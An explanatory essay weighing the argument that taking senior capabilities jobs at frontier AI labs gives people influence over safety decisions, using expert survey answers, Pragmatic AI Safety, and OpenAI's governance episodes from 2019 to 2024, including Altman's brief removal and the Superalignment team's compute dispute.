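# Does a senior capabilities job at a frontier AI lab give influence over safety?

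## The argument for seeking rank, and the objections of 2022

Some people who fear that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe argue that they should take jobs making AI systems more capable at a frontier lab, rise through the company, and then use their seniority to steer its decisions about safety. This is known as the seat-at-the-table argument. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Critics reply that these jobs speed up the technology these people fear, and that few of them become senior enough for their opinion to be decisive.

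Labs hire people for both capabilities work and safety work. Capabilities work is research and engineering that makes AI systems more able in general, including pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict huge quantities of text. Safety work is research and practice meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, such as testing a model for dangerous behaviour before release. Some work serves both purposes. For example, training a chatbot on human ratings of its answers reduces harmful answers and also makes the chatbot a better product.

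Researchers propose training runs and test the results, but a small group around the chief executive usually decides how much computing power a run gets and when the model goes on sale. Safety teams mostly advise. The board of directors (or, at Google DeepMind, the parent company) can dismiss the chief executive, as OpenAI's board did for a few days in November 2023. People with a recognised right to make or block such decisions have formal authority. An employee without it may still have bargaining power, meaning they can influence their employer because their refusal or departure would hurt the company. The seat-at-the-table argument is mostly about formal authority, though some reasons people give for it concern bargaining power.

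### What the defenders say

80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* is a good record of the reasoning on both sides. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, asked the 22 people it considered best informed whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take roles that advance capabilities. Eleven answered anonymously. They seem to have written in 2022 or very early 2023, because one uses attendance figures from a 2021 conference and another looks ahead to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The organisation picked people it knew to disagree, so the answers are useful for their reasoning but are weak evidence of how many experts held each view.

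Expert 8 makes the fullest case for taking such a job, arguing that much of the good safety researchers do comes from influencing the norms of their field and their employer, and less of it from their papers. Other fields will have to adopt safety researchers' discoveries, so it helps to have people who care about the risk in prominent positions throughout AI organisations. Expert 8 also thinks the downside is tiny. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more person adds 1/6,000 to the workforce, in a field that already attracts billions of dollars. Expert 8 says this reasoning does not apply to big actors such as labs and funders.

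Expert 10 agrees that one engineer or researcher usually makes little difference to the pace of AI, but describes a more modest kind of influence. In Expert 10's view, employees should spend at least 95 per cent of their working time doing their jobs well, and the rest watching what the company does, asking for its reasons, and objecting when something seems wrong. Criticism carries far more weight when it comes from a high performer, so Expert 10 thinks people who are performing badly should fix that or leave, and stay out of debates about strategy. A valued engineer three levels below the chief executive could follow this advice without a promotion, and their criticism would carry weight at least partly because of how much the company would lose if they quit.

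Expert 4 is the most cautious of the three, listing considerations of similar size on both sides and warning against confidence in any answer. When pressed for a default, Expert 4 favours taking a capabilities role to lobby for safety if the role is very senior, and opposes it if the role is junior. Expert 4 does support taking a junior role to learn skills, with precautions against a change of views. Hardly anyone is offered a very senior role at the start of a career, so the advice on lobbying suits an established researcher choosing between employers much better than a graduate who hopes to be influential in ten years.

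Expert 11 offers a version of the argument that does not depend on winning debates inside the lab. In this view, existential risk depends above all on whether the first few labs to build transformative AI can deal with one another and the public in good faith, well enough to agree on norms and enforce them. If an employee, without deceiving anyone, lowered by 1 per cent one lab's estimate of the chance that a rival would betray it, Expert 11 would consider that a significant contribution, and probably enough to justify a capabilities job at a large lab. A tenth of that might be too little. Expert 11 thinks people who cannot judge whether they are having this effect should stay out of capabilities research. It is hard to see how anyone could measure a 1 per cent shift of this kind, but a candidate who applies the threshold must at least say what the job is supposed to achieve.

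### Four conditions

For a junior person, the plan works only if four things happen. The person has to reach a post that carries a say over training or release. On arrival, the person must still hold the views that motivated the climb. A decision must then come up in which those views point to a different choice from the one the lab would otherwise make. And the person has to change the outcome. Since each step matters only if the earlier ones have succeeded, the overall chance is a product:

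chance of changing a decision = P(reach the post) × P(keep the views) × P(meet such a decision) × P(change it)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a new recruit has a 5 per cent chance of reaching a decision-making post, a 60 per cent chance of keeping the same views, a 50 per cent chance of facing a decision that depends on those views, and a 20 per cent chance of changing it. The chance of all four happening is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.003, or 3 in 1,000. Although three of the four figures are not especially pessimistic, the result is small because they are multiplied together.

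The same calculation explains why Expert 4 cares so much about seniority. For someone who already has the post, the 0.05 becomes 1, and the chance rises twentyfold, to 6 per cent.

A defender could object that the plan is meant for a community, not one person. If 100 people each have an independent 0.3 per cent chance of changing a decision, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is about 26 per cent. That is a fair point, but the 100 people would also do 100 careers' worth of capabilities work. Their chances are also not independent, since many of them would work for the same few chief executives, and a lab that ignores one safety-minded director will probably ignore the next.

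Timing makes the middle of the chain, rising to a deciding post, harder than it looks. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) cites a report for the US Department of Defense which estimated that about 75 per cent of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. If AI is similar, a person who needs a decade to reach a deciding post may find most of the important choices already made. Expert 4 adds that faster progress leaves people who care about safety less time to gain rank. Capabilities work therefore shortens the period in which the plan can work, though each person's contribution may shorten it only slightly.

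The last condition also depends on who would otherwise have held the post. If someone else would have made the same choice, taking the post has changed nothing. The post matters most at a lab where the other candidates care little about safety, but at such a lab colleagues are also most likely to outvote whoever holds it.

### The cost of the climb

A chance of 3 in 1,000 may still be worth taking if the decision is important enough and the harm done along the way is small enough. Expert 8's fraction can be used to express that harm roughly as time. If an average researcher supplies 1/6,000 of the field's progress, a year of that person's work brings AI systems forward by 1/6,000 of a year, or about an hour and a half. Ten years of work brings them forward by about 15 hours. To break even at a chance of 0.003, the changed decision would have to do as much good as delaying the whole field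 by 15 hours divided by 0.003, or roughly 200 days. That is a lot of good for one decision to do, though a safety rule that other labs copied might do it.

However, average researchers do not usually get senior jobs. Expert 9, who opposes capabilities work, observes that the AI field is small and its talent extremely concentrated, so the best researchers and engineers each account for a large share of total progress. The abilities that win promotion at a frontier lab also make a person's capabilities work effective.

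*Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 series of posts by Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, and Thomas Woodside, gives some idea of the size of this effect. Hendrycks and Woodside looked at 26,381 researchers who had led at least one paper at a top machine-learning conference between 2016 and 2020. The top 1 per cent had 35.5 per cent of the citations to such papers, and the top 0.1 per cent had 13.6 per cent. A researcher in the top 1 per cent therefore had about 35 times the average number of citations, and one in the top 0.1 per cent about 136 times. Citations are a crude measure of contributions to progress, but they allow a comparison. The illustrative table below combines these multiples with the 1/6,000 estimate and the chances used above to show how long a delay to the field the changed decision would have to match in value.

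| Researcher | Acceleration over ten years | Break-even with a 5% chance of the post | Break-even if the post is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 15 hours | about 200 days | about 10 days |
| Top 1% | 22 days | about 20 years | about 1 year |
| Top 0.1% | 83 days | about 76 years | about 4 years |

Talent can raise the odds of promotion from 5 per cent to at most 100 per cent, a twentyfold gain, but it can increase the acceleration by more than that. On these figures, a top researcher who is sure of getting the post faces a higher bar than an average one with a 5 per cent chance. Different figures would soften this result. But the 1/6,000 estimate counts everyone at a large conference, most of whom work on problems with little bearing on frontier models. A member of a lab's pretraining team has far fewer peers, so the true share could be much larger.

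One defence of taking such a job is that if the lab would otherwise have hired somebody nearly as good, the person who takes it adds only the difference between the two. Expert 6 adds that work very similar to what others are doing anyway has less effect on when powerful AI arrives. But this defence is weakest for exceptional people, who are hard to replace. Expert 6 also advises against work on the main bottlenecks to general AI, such as making the training of large models more efficient, unless it has a clear benefit for safety or careful safeguards, and does not consider a career advantage enough to justify it. Following this advice would rule out some of the most direct routes to seniority.

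Senior jobs can be worse in this respect than junior ones. Expert 1 is relaxed about early-career people learning their trade at a lab, but is more concerned about certain roles, usually senior, that advance capabilities a great deal and teach little that is useful for safety. Examples are raising money for a lab and publicising its results in a way that creates hype. Expert 8 put a marginal individual's effect at 1/6,000, but said the estimate does not apply to big actors. A person who reaches the top through such roles has become part of a big actor, so the estimate no longer covers them.

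Expert 3 raises a drawback missing from the table. If conscientious people refused to do capabilities work until there was a better plan for safety, their refusal would influence the culture of the field, and each one who joins a lab weakens that influence. Expert 3 thinks the harm of hastening powerful AI completely outweighs the benefit of being able to influence capabilities researchers from within.

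Much of this stems from a disagreement about how much delay matters. Expert 8 does not believe that general AI arriving slightly earlier would reduce safety much, compared with the benefit of being well placed when the critical period comes. Expert 9 thinks researchers are unlikely to solve alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) before the first general AI, so any slowdown matters. Someone who shares Expert 8's view can accept every figure in the table and still take the job, because they think a month's delay does little for safety compared with a good decision at the right moment.

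### The case for doing safety work directly

Hendrycks and Woodside wanted researchers to avoid the trade altogether. One of the three pillars of *Pragmatic AI Safety* is to minimize capabilities externalities, which are gains in general AI capability that come as a side effect of safety work. They advised researchers to leave general capabilities to the wider machine-learning community, which was already pursuing them eagerly, and to work on safety problems that could already be studied with existing models. They thought it neither cautious nor necessary to spend years on general capabilities before turning to a particular safety problem. They also considered the field too unpredictable for such plans, since new methods regularly replaced old ones.

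Hendrycks and Mazeika explain the idea with anomaly detection, which means noticing when an input is unlike anything a model learned from. Models that classify ordinary images more accurately also tend to be better at spotting anomalies. A researcher can therefore improve a safety score by building a more capable model, but ordinary progress would have brought the same safety gain. The series estimated by extrapolation that even a model with perfect accuracy would score only about 88 per cent on a standard measure of anomaly detection, so going further takes methods aimed at the safety problem itself. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure a method's effect on both safety and general capability, and aim to improve the balance between them.

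This approach needs enough problems to work on. In the fifth post of the series, Hendrycks and Woodside go through a long list of problems and assess each for side effects on capabilities. Most anomaly-detection research, for instance, tries to get better warnings from a fixed model, so it doesn't make the model more capable. Training image classifiers to resist deliberately misleading inputs made them less accurate on normal ones. If Hendrycks and Woodside are right, a person who wants to do useful safety research does not need to work on capabilities first.

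Some of the anonymous experts doubted that safety and capabilities can be separated so neatly. Expert 2 thought a complete solution would have to include areas where the two are mixed, and that sending everyone into the purer areas was a mistake. Hendrycks and Woodside did accept that capabilities advances could sometimes be worth making for a relative gain in safety, especially if safety research ever became impossible without them.

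Labs also justify building powerful AI by arguing that if it is coming anyway, the people with the best intentions should build it first, and many of their employees agree. In reply to research teams that claim the purest motivations and conclude that they must race ahead, Hendrycks and Mazeika say it is highly doubtful that any organisation can reliably keep a large lead over the whole field. Even if one could, they argue, racing would not necessarily reduce risk more than putting the same resources into safety research. This matters for the seat-at-the-table argument because a seat is worth more at a lab that stays ahead, which gives someone seeking rank a reason to want their lab to win. However, Hendrycks and Mazeika also say that capabilities are neither good nor bad in themselves and that humanity will eventually need them to reach its potential.

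These objections address capabilities work done for the sake of research or to win a race. A list of promising safety problems does not answer the argument for doing such work to gain rank, because solving those problems gives nobody a vote on whether to release a model. On influence, parts of Hendrycks and Woodside's writing support the argument for seeking rank. They expected that experiments on the most advanced systems would become extraordinarily expensive and that a very small number of people would set the direction of research on them. Most top researchers had little sympathy for safety, so Hendrycks and Woodside wanted to win over more of them and to train more safety-conscious people to become top researchers.

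They also thought that leading researchers dismiss complaints about danger, especially from people who have contributed little to the field. Anyone who wanted credibility had to keep a high ratio of contributions to complaints. This is very close to Expert 10's remark about high performers, except that here contributions to safety also count, as long as machine-learning researchers can recognise their value. A person could therefore earn credibility in the field without making models more capable, but it is less clear whether that credibility would give them influence inside a company.

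Borrowing from the economist Milton Friedman, Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that real change tends to come in a crisis, and that what people then do depends on the ideas already available. A researcher who has spent years making a safety method simple and reliable may therefore influence the decision without being among those who make it. Hendrycks and Mazeika also give reasons to care who makes such decisions. The factors they list as making accidents more or less likely include the prudence of an organisation's leaders, the staff and computing power its safety team receives, and competitive pressure to cut corners. A senior person could affect the first two directly.

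Hendrycks himself once made a small trade of the kind the series warns against. According to the series, he worked on general capabilities for a week early in his career to secure autonomy in his research, then switched at once to safety. During that week he created the GELU, a mathematical function used inside neural networks, which later became a standard component of language models such as BERT and GPT-3. He gained the freedom to choose his own research topics, which is much less than authority over a company. The example also shows that time spent is a poor measure of acceleration, because an able person can make a lasting contribution to capabilities in a week.

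## What senior people achieved at OpenAI, 2020 to 2024

OpenAI is the first real test of these arguments because people who feared a catastrophe from AI held some of its most senior posts. It began as a non-profit in 2015. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money, but the non-profit's board kept control over that company and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

### Dario Amodei's departure

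Dario Amodei was about as senior as a researcher can be without joining the board. On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that he was leaving his post as vice-president of research after nearly five years. The company credited him with helping to build GPT-2 and GPT-3, its main language models, and with setting the direction of research alongside Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist.

His position also gave him influence over policy. By his own account, Amodei began drafting OpenAI's charter in early 2018 and argued for an unusual promise that OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and help it if that rival came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as a person) first. OpenAI adopted this "merge and assist" clause. This is probably the clearest documented case of a senior researcher there getting a safety policy accepted.

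The clause was weakened in 2019, when OpenAI was negotiating a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a 2026 New Yorker investigation's account of the negotiations. Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with the clause at the top, and Altman agreed to keep it. In June 2019, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision allowing Microsoft to block any merger. Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and made another colleague confirm it. Altman says he does not remember this.

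Both sides were polite when Amodei left. OpenAI said his new project would probably focus less on products and more on research, and he told colleagues that they all shared the goal of safe AGI. He has since been much blunter. In an interview covered by The Decoder, he said that although he had led the GPT-3 project, people above him made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and releases, and he had stopped trusting their sincerity. In June 2026, he similarly asked why anyone would argue with a person whose vision they do not share and whom they do not trust (Business Today, 2026). His later account fits the story about Microsoft, but he now gives it as the head of a competitor.

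Three of the four conditions for the plan to work seem to have held, at least in part. Amodei reached a senior position, kept his views, and faced decisions where they mattered. He failed to change the Microsoft contract. The plan failed earlier on releases, because a vice-president of research did not have the final say over them.

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, partly because they thought OpenAI was putting too much emphasis on commercial products, according to Fortune's profile of him. A defender of capabilities careers can argue that his record at OpenAI helped him attract the colleagues and investors he needed to start his own lab. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not show that they were safe, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced comparable frameworks within a year. A critic can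 reply that GPT-3 was a large advance in capabilities, that OpenAI kept it when he left, and that one more frontier lab is now competing. Anthropic also weakened its promise in February 2026. In either case, most of this influence came from leaving with a group of colleagues rather than from the authority he had held at OpenAI.

### The vote to remove Sam Altman

Sutskever, unlike Amodei, had a vote on who ran the company. In autumn 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Three were insiders: Altman, Sutskever and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. They were one vote short of a majority, so they needed Sutskever's.

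In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. He then wrote a 52-page memo at the outside directors' request, relying heavily on screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Fortune (2026) reports that he confirmed the memo's central charge, a "consistent pattern of lying", when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

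The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it. There is little evidence that the dispute was really about safety, though many people assumed it was. Toner testified in 2026 that there was no single cause, and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode and found a breakdown in trust. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, or about the pace of development. Fortune (2024) reports that the firm found the board had "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

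OpenAI released only a summary of the review, and the directors who oversaw it had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back. But Toner, who had no reason to protect him, gave much the same account of the cause. Safety seems to have mattered indirectly. According to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Sutskever testified that Altman's behavior was "not conducive to any grand goal", and he counted building safe AGI among those goals. A board that cannot trust what the chief executive tells it cannot check how careful the company is being. The New Yorker reported, for instance, that Altman briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India before completing a required safety review.

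Altman's dismissal lasted less than five days. Murati took over as interim chief executive, and the board soon replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of Twitch. Meyer (2023) reported in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* that by Monday Altman and Brockman were on their way to Microsoft. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and learned of the dismissal only moments before it happened. It now offered to hire all of OpenAI's staff, most of whom threatened to quit.

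Another investor, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let many employees sell shares. Thrive paused the deal and suggested it would go ahead only if Altman returned. Employees therefore had jobs waiting for them if the board refused to reinstate Altman, and could expect to sell shares if it brought him back. Some were surely loyal to Altman as well, and the board had given them little reason to take its side.

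A board that dismisses a chief executive cannot make people work for the successor. If OpenAI's staff had moved to Microsoft, the non-profit would have controlled a nearly empty company, and the same researchers would have carried on under Altman at a firm where the board had no authority. Toner told OpenAI's executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever disagreed and signed the letter calling for Altman's return. He explained: "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*).

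Sutskever also had a financial interest in the company's survival. According to CTech, he testified that his stake was worth around $7 billion by the time of the trial. In his deposition he denied having worried about his shares that weekend, a claim others can't really check.

His scientific standing did not help much either. He said in the deposition that he had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way, which was a serious misjudgement. Researchers at OpenAI had bargaining power as a group, and they used it to bring Altman back.

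Poor execution may be part of the explanation. Good Morning America quotes WilmerHale's finding that the board acted on an "abridged timeframe", without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. Sutskever himself called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. With a successor ready and the evidence set out, the board might have kept more of the staff, but Microsoft and Thrive would still have had the same money at stake.

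Sutskever, Toner and McCauley all lost their board seats. Of the four conditions, Sutskever clearly met the first, and he seems to have kept his concern about safety, since he later founded Safe Superintelligence. The third is doubtful, because the board voted on whether to trust the chief executive, not on a training run or a release. He changed the outcome, but only for a few days.

### The promise to the Superalignment team

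In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, a longtime safety researcher. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute here means computing power.

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller share through the ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions. The New Yorker's sources put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent of the company's compute, and a researcher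 on the team said that most of this was on the oldest cluster with the worst chips. OpenAI disputes that it was saving better hardware for profitable work.

The 20 per cent and the 1 or 2 per cent may not be shares of the same total, so the team did not necessarily get less than a tenth of what OpenAI had promised. OpenAI promised a share of the compute it had secured by July 2023, while the later figure seems to be a share of what it had when the team was at work. The promise was also vaguely worded. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years with most of the total in the fourth.

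If the promise meant 5 per cent a year and OpenAI's total compute had doubled, the team would have been due 2.5 per cent of the new total. A share of 1 or 2 per cent would then have been 60 or 20 per cent too small. The team might even have been on schedule if most of the compute was due in the fourth year, but OpenAI disbanded it in less than a year. When Leike complained, Murati reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic, which suggests that OpenAI was not planning to deliver the compute later.

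The dispute also gives some idea of how much a powerful patron could help. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough political capital to win arguments over compute, and that he played no part in running the team after the board crisis. Five of them said the shortage then got worse. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. If so, Sutskever had been unable to fix the problem even as a co-founder with a board seat, before he fell out with Altman.

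Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. On 17 May Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. According to OODA Loop, he added that he had disagreed with the leadership about its core priorities for quite some time before reaching "a breaking point". Goldman (2024) reports that he ended by telling OpenAI's employees that they could change its culture and that he was counting on them.

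Altman and Brockman replied that they were grateful to Leike and that safety work had to keep improving to match the stakes of each new model. They described an approach based more on testing models under development and less on theories about how to make future ones safe. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions about the compute. It moved the remaining members of the team, which had once included about 25 people, to other groups.

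The plan failed for Leike at the first condition, because leading a safety team did not give him control over how the company divided its computing power. He did keep his views, and the relevant decision came up every quarter. The promise was easy to make because it had no schedule, but it does suggest that safety researchers had some bargaining power in 2023. Leike later called it "a pretty effective retention tool", so the company evidently thought the researchers were worth keeping.

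### A board seat that came with a grant

Funding OpenAI was a quicker route to formal authority than promotion. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about risks from advanced AI, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and the foundation's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. He did not have to spend years on capabilities work first, although the grant helped fund a lab that was doing it.

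Karnofsky's board seat gave him one vote. When OpenAI was creating its for-profit company, he objected that the plan seriously undervalued the non-profit. He voted against it, according to notes from the time that the New Yorker cites. A lawyer for the board then warned that his dissent might be a reason to investigate the new structure further, and the minutes recorded an abstention, apparently without his consent. OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining. The restructuring went ahead. Karnofsky therefore met the first condition immediately and still held his views when an important decision came, but he could not change the result.

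Holden Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it that year. In November 2023, her vote helped remove Altman for a few days. Microsoft had no vote on the board, but its offer to hire OpenAI's staff did more to decide the outcome than any director's vote.

### Successes that are harder to see

The public knows about these cases mainly because they ended in resignations, leaked documents and a lawsuit. If a senior researcher privately persuades colleagues to spend another month testing a model, outsiders will probably never hear of it. There is also some bias in the other direction. OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged people who left from criticising it, which must have kept some failures quiet, and labs like to publicise their own caution. Still, anyone judging by the headlines will tend to underrate what senior people achieve.

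A few possible successes are on record besides the charter. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse, and released it that November. Amodei had helped build the model and was already senior, so he may well have influenced the delay, but it is hard to tell whether OpenAI would have acted differently without him.

Leike probably had more effect on OpenAI's products through his research than through his rank. He worked on InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human ratings to follow instructions, and then on ChatGPT, which it trained in much the same way. This training was a success, but it had a large side effect on capabilities because it also made the models much easier to sell.

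The best-documented case of OpenAI abandoning a dangerous idea dates from its early years. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told the New Yorker that Brockman wanted to set up a prisoner's dilemma among governments, in which each would feel that refusing to fund OpenAI was dangerous. Page Hedley, a policy adviser whom Amodei had hired, was appalled, but executives discussed the approach with at least one potential donor. Brockman says he never seriously considered auctioning AI to governments. The company dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting. Hedley thought Altman always gave more weight to the prospect of losing staff than to the argument that the plan might start a war between great powers.

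## Whether labs change the people who join them, 2023 to 2025

People usually call it capture when a lab's incentives and social setting change a member's views or silence their objections. Dario Amodei, Sutskever and Leike all seem to have stayed worried about safety while they held senior jobs at OpenAI, but they fell out with the company, so they are a poor guide to the people who stayed. Someone who joined a lab fearing a catastrophe and gradually stopped worrying would have no reason to resign or talk to a reporter.

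Most of the evidence below comes from people who have worked at labs or who advise others on whether to join one. They describe what they noticed or what they expect, and none of them compared a group of employees' views before and after they joined. Their accounts make capture plausible but can't show how common it is.

### How capture could work

In 80,000 Hours' survey, Expert 1 reported that people at capabilities labs tend to have or develop the view that alignment will be fairly easy, and guessed that motivated reasoning and social conformity were a significant part of the explanation. People who work on making models more capable have an obvious reason to hope that powerful AI will be safe, and motivated reasoning occurs when such a hope affects which arguments they find convincing. Some probably held this view before joining, since people who already think alignment is easy have fewer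 qualms about taking the job.

Friends and colleagues may change people's views as much as the work does. Expert 4 described a hypothetical case that would not be surprising, in which someone goes to OpenAI or DeepMind to learn skills, makes friends with AI researchers and comes to admire the systems they build. This person ends up agreeing that people exaggerate the risk, without ever hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start.

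A researcher who was about to join a lab's safety team similarly predicted that people's views drift towards the median of those they read and talk to every day. The median lab employee is probably less afraid of future systems than a typical safety researcher. However, a safety team in a large lab can be its own social circle, which gives its members some protection from this drift. Someone rising through capabilities work has less protection, because most of their close colleagues have chosen to build more powerful models.

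Pay creates a different kind of pressure. Labs give staff part of their pay in equity, which is worth more if the company does well. 80,000 Hours' career guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, rewritten 2024) warns of "golden handcuffs". Pay is often high and, at least for the first few years, rewards people for staying, and some employees stay longer than they think they should. Employees of Google DeepMind and Meta can easily sell their shares because Alphabet and Meta are publicly traded, but in these years staff at OpenAI and Anthropic could sell only occasionally.

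The conflict of interest also grows with rank. Joe Carlsmith (2025), a philosopher who went to work for Anthropic, points out in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that people who influence a lab's safety decisions can directly affect how it trades safety against the value of its equity. A person with a say over releases can affect the share price much more than a junior engineer can, and is likely to own more shares.

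A lab's culture can also change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 100 people join a lab and half are worried about catastrophe. If 20 per cent of the worried people and 5 per cent of the others leave each year, about 26 worried people and 43 others will remain after three years. Departures alone will have reduced the worried share from 50 to 37 per cent. Promotions could widen the gap if managers favour people who agree with them, though this is an inference about how companies work, and nobody has documented it at a lab.

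80,000 Hours warns applicants that a company's managers and staff are "selected for their belief in the company's decisions", so asking only them gives a biased picture. It has also heard of companies encouraging people who applied for jobs reducing catastrophic risk to try for other roles instead. Expert 1 described a more gradual diversion from safety work, in which someone in a comfortable capabilities job keeps getting promoted and never gets around to the most important safety work. This complicates the seat-at-the-table argument, because the promotions that bring a person closer to having influence also give them more reason to stay in capabilities work.

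Finally, a contract can stop people from criticising a lab even if their views have not changed. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressured departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreements existed. Employees who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign, although he expected to lose equity that made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

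After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. Anthropic had secret non-disparagement agreements too, but according to Carlsmith it has discontinued them and no longer enforces the old ones. Agreements like these mainly reduce the influence a person can gain by leaving, since a resignation puts less pressure on a company if the person can't explain it.

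People who want to rise may also censor themselves. 80,000 Hours advises employees to be selective about which objections they raise, because some could hurt their chances of advancement. This is sensible in any single dispute, but someone who always saves their influence for a more important decision can end up, over ten years, behaving much like a person who has no objections.

As precautions, Expert 4 in the survey advised people to keep friends who worry about existential risk and to continue reading new work on it. Expert 10 advised them to avoid any financial or psychological situation that would make it hard to leave, and to keep asking themselves whether they still could. Expert 1 was most enthusiastic about alignment researchers who spend some of their careers at labs and some elsewhere. None of the three offered evidence that these precautions work, but most of them have little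 downside. Expert 1's is the exception for people seeking senior jobs, because moving in and out of a lab can delay promotion.

### The case for staying out

Joe Rogero, who thinks a global halt to superhuman AI is a goal worth taking seriously, tells software engineers never to work at a frontier lab. He argues that labs mainly produce research that brings superhuman machines closer, and that none is on track to make such machines safe. He applies this to safety jobs too, because he thinks most safety work at labs either helps them keep building larger models or gives them an excuse to. Labs also quickly put safety techniques into products, as they did with training on human ratings.

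Rogero finds it hard even to make a good argument for steering a lab from inside. A person would have to get an influential job in an organisation already committed to acceleration, avoid capture, push the whole organisation against its economic incentives, and survive the backlash for long enough to make a difference. Surviving the backlash is a useful addition to the four conditions for the plan to work, which are otherwise similar. Sutskever managed to remove Altman but could not make the removal last.

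Rogero thinks that people have already tried to make AI safer from inside labs and failed because of the labs' incentives. OpenAI's history supports him, but most of the evidence comes from that one company, which had an unusually popular chief executive and a share sale pending at the crucial moment. His firmest claim is that nobody entering the field now will be in a position to slow superhuman AI from inside a lab. That is a strong objection to a graduate's ten-year plan, but it doesn't settle the question for an established researcher who has already been offered a senior post.

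Some employees hope to warn the public if they see something alarming. Rogero is more sympathetic to this, but expects labs to restrict the most important information to senior staff as the stakes rise. A newcomer is unlikely to get better access than current employees who privately plan to do the same. A whistleblower usually gets only one chance, since the company can move them away from sensitive research afterwards, so they may wait for unmistakable evidence until it is too late.

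Rogero also rejects the argument that a safety-minded engineer is preferable to whoever the lab would hire instead. That argument relies partly on the engineer being no better at the job than the other hire, and Rogero would not want humanity's future to depend on his not being too good at his job. He recommends working on policy or for independent research organisations.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, objected in 2023 to a version of the argument that applies to a whole company. Anthropic's founders wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that AI's impact might be comparable to that of the industrial revolution, perhaps within a decade, and that they were not confident it would go well. They responded by building frontier models themselves. Habryka thought the plan was essentially to be the good guys and do a lot of capabilities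 research, so that "we will have a seat at the table when AI gets really dangerous".

Habryka objected that this plan relied so heavily on trusting Anthropic's leaders, though he did not consider it inherently doomed. Andy Matuschak preserved the objection in his notes on Anthropic. Without that trust, Habryka argued, Anthropic was just another competitor in an arms race. He said he was only marginally better at judging the moral character of its leaders than that of the leaders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major investor in Anthropic before a jury convicted him of fraud.

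The company-level version avoids one weakness of the individual plan, because founders don't need anyone to promote them. But a lab has to stay near the frontier to keep its influence, so it faces the same commercial pressure it hopes to moderate in others. An employee who joins to strengthen the lab's position is betting that both their own priorities and those of the lab's leaders will last. That bet looks riskier since 2026, when Anthropic weakened its promise to pause.

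### The case for going in

Nick Joseph, who led the pretraining team at Anthropic, defended jobs like his in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised an objection from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly opposes capabilities work at leading labs because it leaves less time to solve safety problems.

Joseph partly agreed. He was sceptical of taking capabilities jobs to build career capital, meaning skills, contacts and a reputation to use later. He estimated that only tens of people worked on large language models in 2021, and thousands by 2024. He had become better at his job in that time, but thought he probably had far more potential for impact in 2021. Someone who expects powerful AI in five years and spends two of them building skills has used 40 per cent of the time. The same reasoning counts against working up slowly to a post with decision-making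 power.

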